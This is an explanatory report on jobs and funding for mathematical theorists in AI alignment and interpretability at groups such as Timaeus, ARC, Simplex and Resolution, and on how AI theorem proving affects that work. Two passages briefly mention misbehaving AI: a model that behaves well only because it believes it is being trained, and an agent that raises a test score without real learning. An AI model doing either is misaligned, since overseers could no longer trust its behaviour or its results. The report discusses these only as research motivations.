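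The Amplified Oversight group studies debates between AI systems, in which a dishonest debater can hide a flaw by splitting an easy problem into many hard ones. The group designed a form of debate that makes this trick less effective, but it spends most of its effort on experiments. The wider safety team used to favour conceptual approaches that might work for superhuman AI, and now does more work on current Gemini models. A theorist could still find a job there, but probably not on the interpretability team.

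OpenAI has funded theoretical work by researchers it does not employ. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AISI, and said it wanted to support conceptual approaches that people could pursue outside the leading labs. AISI received more than 800 applications for the first round and chose 60 projects in fields including mathematics and learning theory.

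Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, hoped to attract specialists who had never worked on safety. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) mentioned complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, and the mathematics of how networks learn. The grants, of up to £1 million each, could pay a university mathematician for a year or two without a change of employer. But applications have closed, and UK AISI says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

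### Employers that pay for theory

Three small groups have employed theorists to work on interpretability itself. Of these, Timaeus has the best-documented growth. It opened in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year, according to Timaeus. By April 2026 it had about 20 people.

Jobs at Timaeus were not always secure. In January 2026, its *Research scientist and research engineer roles* offered hourly contracts at $50 to $100 an hour. Three months later, Timaeus advertised for three research scientists and an engineer, as employees or contractors, at $80,000 to $200,000 a year. One of the three kinds of scientist it described was a theorist comfortable proving theorems, preferably with a doctorate in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science. Programming experience was helpful but not required.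 This is about as close as any interpretability vacancy comes to a job for a pure mathematician, though Timaeus also wanted someone who could connect formal results to predictions that could be tested by experiment.

Simplex is less suitable for someone who only wants to prove things. Its 2026 *Research Scientist* vacancy in Emeryville, California, is for people who can do rigorous mathematics and also work with real models and data. Simplex prefers candidates with extensive machine learning experience. The salary is $140,000 to $200,000.

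Simplex's funding has become much more secure. In an early funding request, Shai, one of its founders, listed only $30,000 in committed grants. By August 2025 Simplex had a grant from the Astera Institute, a private foundation (Mahalingam, 2025, *Understanding intelligence*). The 2026 job is with Astera itself, which has an endowment of more than $3 billion. Simplex calls itself a small team, with some staff in London, but does not appear to have published its headcount or how much money it receives from Astera.

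The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, is the most purely theoretical of the three. ARC lists five full-time researchers, including Paul Christiano, who returned to lead it in 2026. Buck Shlegeris, who led Redwood's move away from interpretability, is on its board. Most people join as visiting researchers for about ten weeks, and ARC sets a much higher bar for immediate permanent posts. Successful candidates usually have a strong theory background but do not need machine learning experience. An undated listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, a jobs site, gives ARC's salaries as $150,000 to $400,000.

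ARC also takes MATS fellows. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* describes mostly theoretical projects. Applicants should know mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate at a leading university, and be open to a full-time job at ARC by September 2027. For a recent graduate in pure mathematics, this is probably the most direct route into interpretability theory.

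But ARC paused an earlier hiring round for theorists in January 2024, expecting to reopen it in the second half of the year. A pause at an organisation with five researchers can remove a large part of the market for a particular kind of theorist.

Some of Timaeus's 20 people were engineers or ran the organisation, so the three groups together probably employed 15 to 30 theorists in early 2026. That figure is a guess and excludes universities. Dedicated interpretability teams had perhaps 100 to 200 full-time jobs in 2025.

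### A much larger employer in 2026

Researchers from Timaeus and AISI launched Sequent in June 2026. They renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a formal verification start-up was already using the original name, Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Resolution planned to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and said that no large organisation in AI alignment concentrated on theory.

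Resolution soon had the money to grow faster. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in base funding from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The full amount would be slightly more than Goodfire raised in its largest round. *Operations Staff*, a vacancy on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, mentions more than 60 staff within six months.

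Pay has risen too. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists salaries of $236,000 to $930,000 for scientists in Berkeley, and says most people who can run a well-defined project would start at $236,000 or $346,000. If theorists get the same, their lowest salary would be higher than the top of the range Timaeus advertised five months earlier. That salary is still below Anthropic's minimum for a research scientist, and Resolution says it cannot match the shares that leading labs offer.

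| Employer | People | Money | What it wants from theorists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | 4 in 2023, 8 in early 2025, about 20 in April 2026 | $145,000 at the start, about $2.5 million for 2025 | Proofs that lead to testable predictions |
| Simplex | "Small team", number unpublished | Astera Institute, amount unpublished | Mathematics and experiments |
| ARC | 5 full-time researchers | Unpublished | Strong theory, with machine learning optional |
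| Resolution | 40 to 80 planned by mid-2028, later more than 60 within six months | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | Experienced researchers who need little supervision |

Many of Resolution's jobs will be outside interpretability. Its possible subjects include AI debate, game theory and learning theory, and it is also hiring philosophers. The two subjects closest to interpretability are Timaeus's research on how structure forms during training and the search for mathematical explanations of what models know, which resembles ARC's work. If a third of 60 staff worked on these two subjects, that would be 20 people, but several would have come from Timaeus, so fewer than 20 of the jobs would be new.

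Junior theorists will gain little directly from Resolution, which does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. It admits that this policy may reduce their opportunities, since it will compete with other groups for the same experienced researchers. It suggests that the field could create posts like postdocs for younger people with their own ideas, and it has a small budget to fund research elsewhere.

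### Why interpretability might need theory

Interpretability researchers still cannot define exactly what they are looking for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the review by Sharkey and colleagues, devotes a section to the lack of solid theoretical foundations for current ways of breaking networks into parts. For example, one SAE might have a single feature for fraud, while a larger one trained on the same activations has separate features for bank fraud and romance scams, and both may reconstruct the activations well. Without a definition of a feature, there is no fact about which SAE is right, and further experiments may only produce another set of features.

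Resolution's founders share Leo Gao's worry about safety methods that stop working without warning. They think most of the labs' alignment methods work but give little insight into when those methods will fail. They want principled reasons to expect a model that behaves well under controlled conditions to do so outside them too. They hope to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then make training fit those assumptions more closely, but they do not expect to prove it for real neural networks.

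Christiano makes a more ambitious argument for ARC's research in the announcement of his return. When physicists or mathematicians find a surprising pattern, they can nearly always explain it eventually. If simulated billiard balls keep gathering at one end of a table, somebody will work out why. But nobody can look inside a language model and calculate what share of a set of mathematics problems it will solve. The only way to find out is to run it. Christiano believes that explanations for such behaviour very probably exist, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the model was.

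An explanation of this kind could show whether a model tells the truth because it is honest or because it believes it is in training. Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He wants a backup ready because people would have little time to invent one during a crisis.

Even if Christiano is right, the field may not need many theorists. He thinks the large majority of alignment work should aim at scientific understanding, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods like ARC's. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Given the stakes, those odds could easily justify having 20 or 50 people do this work, but they don't justify training hundreds.

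### Why sceptics doubt it will pay off

The most telling criticism comes from Resolution's founders, who write that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers build the most advanced models, and that doing so within two or three years would be immensely difficult. Several of them ran Timaeus, one of these non-profits, so they have no obvious reason to be too harsh.

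In early 2025, Timaeus reported that its methods worked on models with billions of parameters and said it hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for current leading models within 6 to 12 months. By April 2026, that period had ended. In its job advertisements that month, Timaeus described research on immediate problems, such as biases in reward models, but did not mention any developer using the results. The researchers made progress on the science, but making it useful took longer than they hoped.

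ARC is still far from being able to explain a working model. It has teamed up with AIcrowd, a company that hosts competitions, on a public contest to improve its methods for estimating the output of small networks. These networks have random weights, so they have not learned anything, and the obvious alternative to ARC's methods is to run the network many times and average the results. ARC reported in 2025 that its theoretical progress was the fastest since at least 2022. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that progress will carry over to trained networks, where the hard part may be explaining what the network learned in training.

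Some employers distrust theoretical research. Shlegeris turned against starting from new concepts because of Redwood's experience, and Google DeepMind limits curiosity-driven work to two weeks, which leaves little time to develop a theory.

Theorists can reply that almost nobody has tried. Four people with $145,000 were unlikely to change how Google trains Gemini, and ARC has only five researchers. This is a fair defence of the past, but it will be weaker in a few years if Resolution spends $160 million with no effect on the leading labs. Christiano expects that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Finding out early is good for research, but a mathematician who leaves a permanent university post to work on the approach should have some idea of what to do next if it fails.

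### Now that AI can prove theorems

In May 2026 an AI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, said he would recommend the result for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's Astra later solved ten more open problems. Outsiders can verify such results using certificates in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

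Theorists whose main skill is proving statements that others have formulated now face very strong competition from AI. Resolution's founders took the Erdős result as a sign that it was time to start. They argue that theory may be easier to automate well than experiments, because a proof is either right or wrong, whereas an AI agent can improve a test score without learning anything true.

They also think that choosing what to prove is harder to automate, and suggest that finding good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. In their view, current models have less of this judgement than the best human researchers.

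Suppose a theorist asks an AI system to prove that an SAE recovers a network's true features whenever only a few are active at once and no two are too similar. The system might produce a correct Lean proof the same day. But Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. It cannot check that a real model's activations satisfy those assumptions, or that the theorem's "features" are the things a safety team needs to find. A person still has to judge whether the theorem is about the right object, and that could be most of the job in interpretability because the field's definitions are unsettled.

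Some employers of theorists have already changed their hiring because of AI. Timaeus said in April 2026 that AI assistants were producing theoretical calculations as well as code, and that the main bottleneck was now checking and directing this work. It especially valued people who could do this, and compared the skill to supervising graduate students. A professor with 20 years' experience of finding mistakes in other people's proofs would have an advantage over a new PhD with better technique.

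These employers are also creating jobs for people who automate the research. ARC wants someone to lead its use of AI and build better tools. Resolution has a research automation track for engineers, according to the *Research Engineer* page on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, and the board's *Research Scientist* page also shows a Resolution vacancy for a "Lean Engineer". Dovetail, another group on the board, has advertised for a contractor to write Lean proofs. These are promising openings for mathematicians who can program, although some may not last if AI systems soon write all the Lean code.

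No employer appears to have announced that it is cutting theorists' jobs because of AI. In 2026, the best year yet for AI mathematics, Resolution was hiring theorists and Christiano expected ARC to grow rapidly. AI may make a good theorist more valuable, because one person can test many more ideas when proofs take less work. Beginners are at greater risk, because they traditionally learned judgement by working for years on the smaller problems that an AI system can now solve. ARC's visiting posts and MATS places still give some beginners a chance to learn, but there are very few of either.
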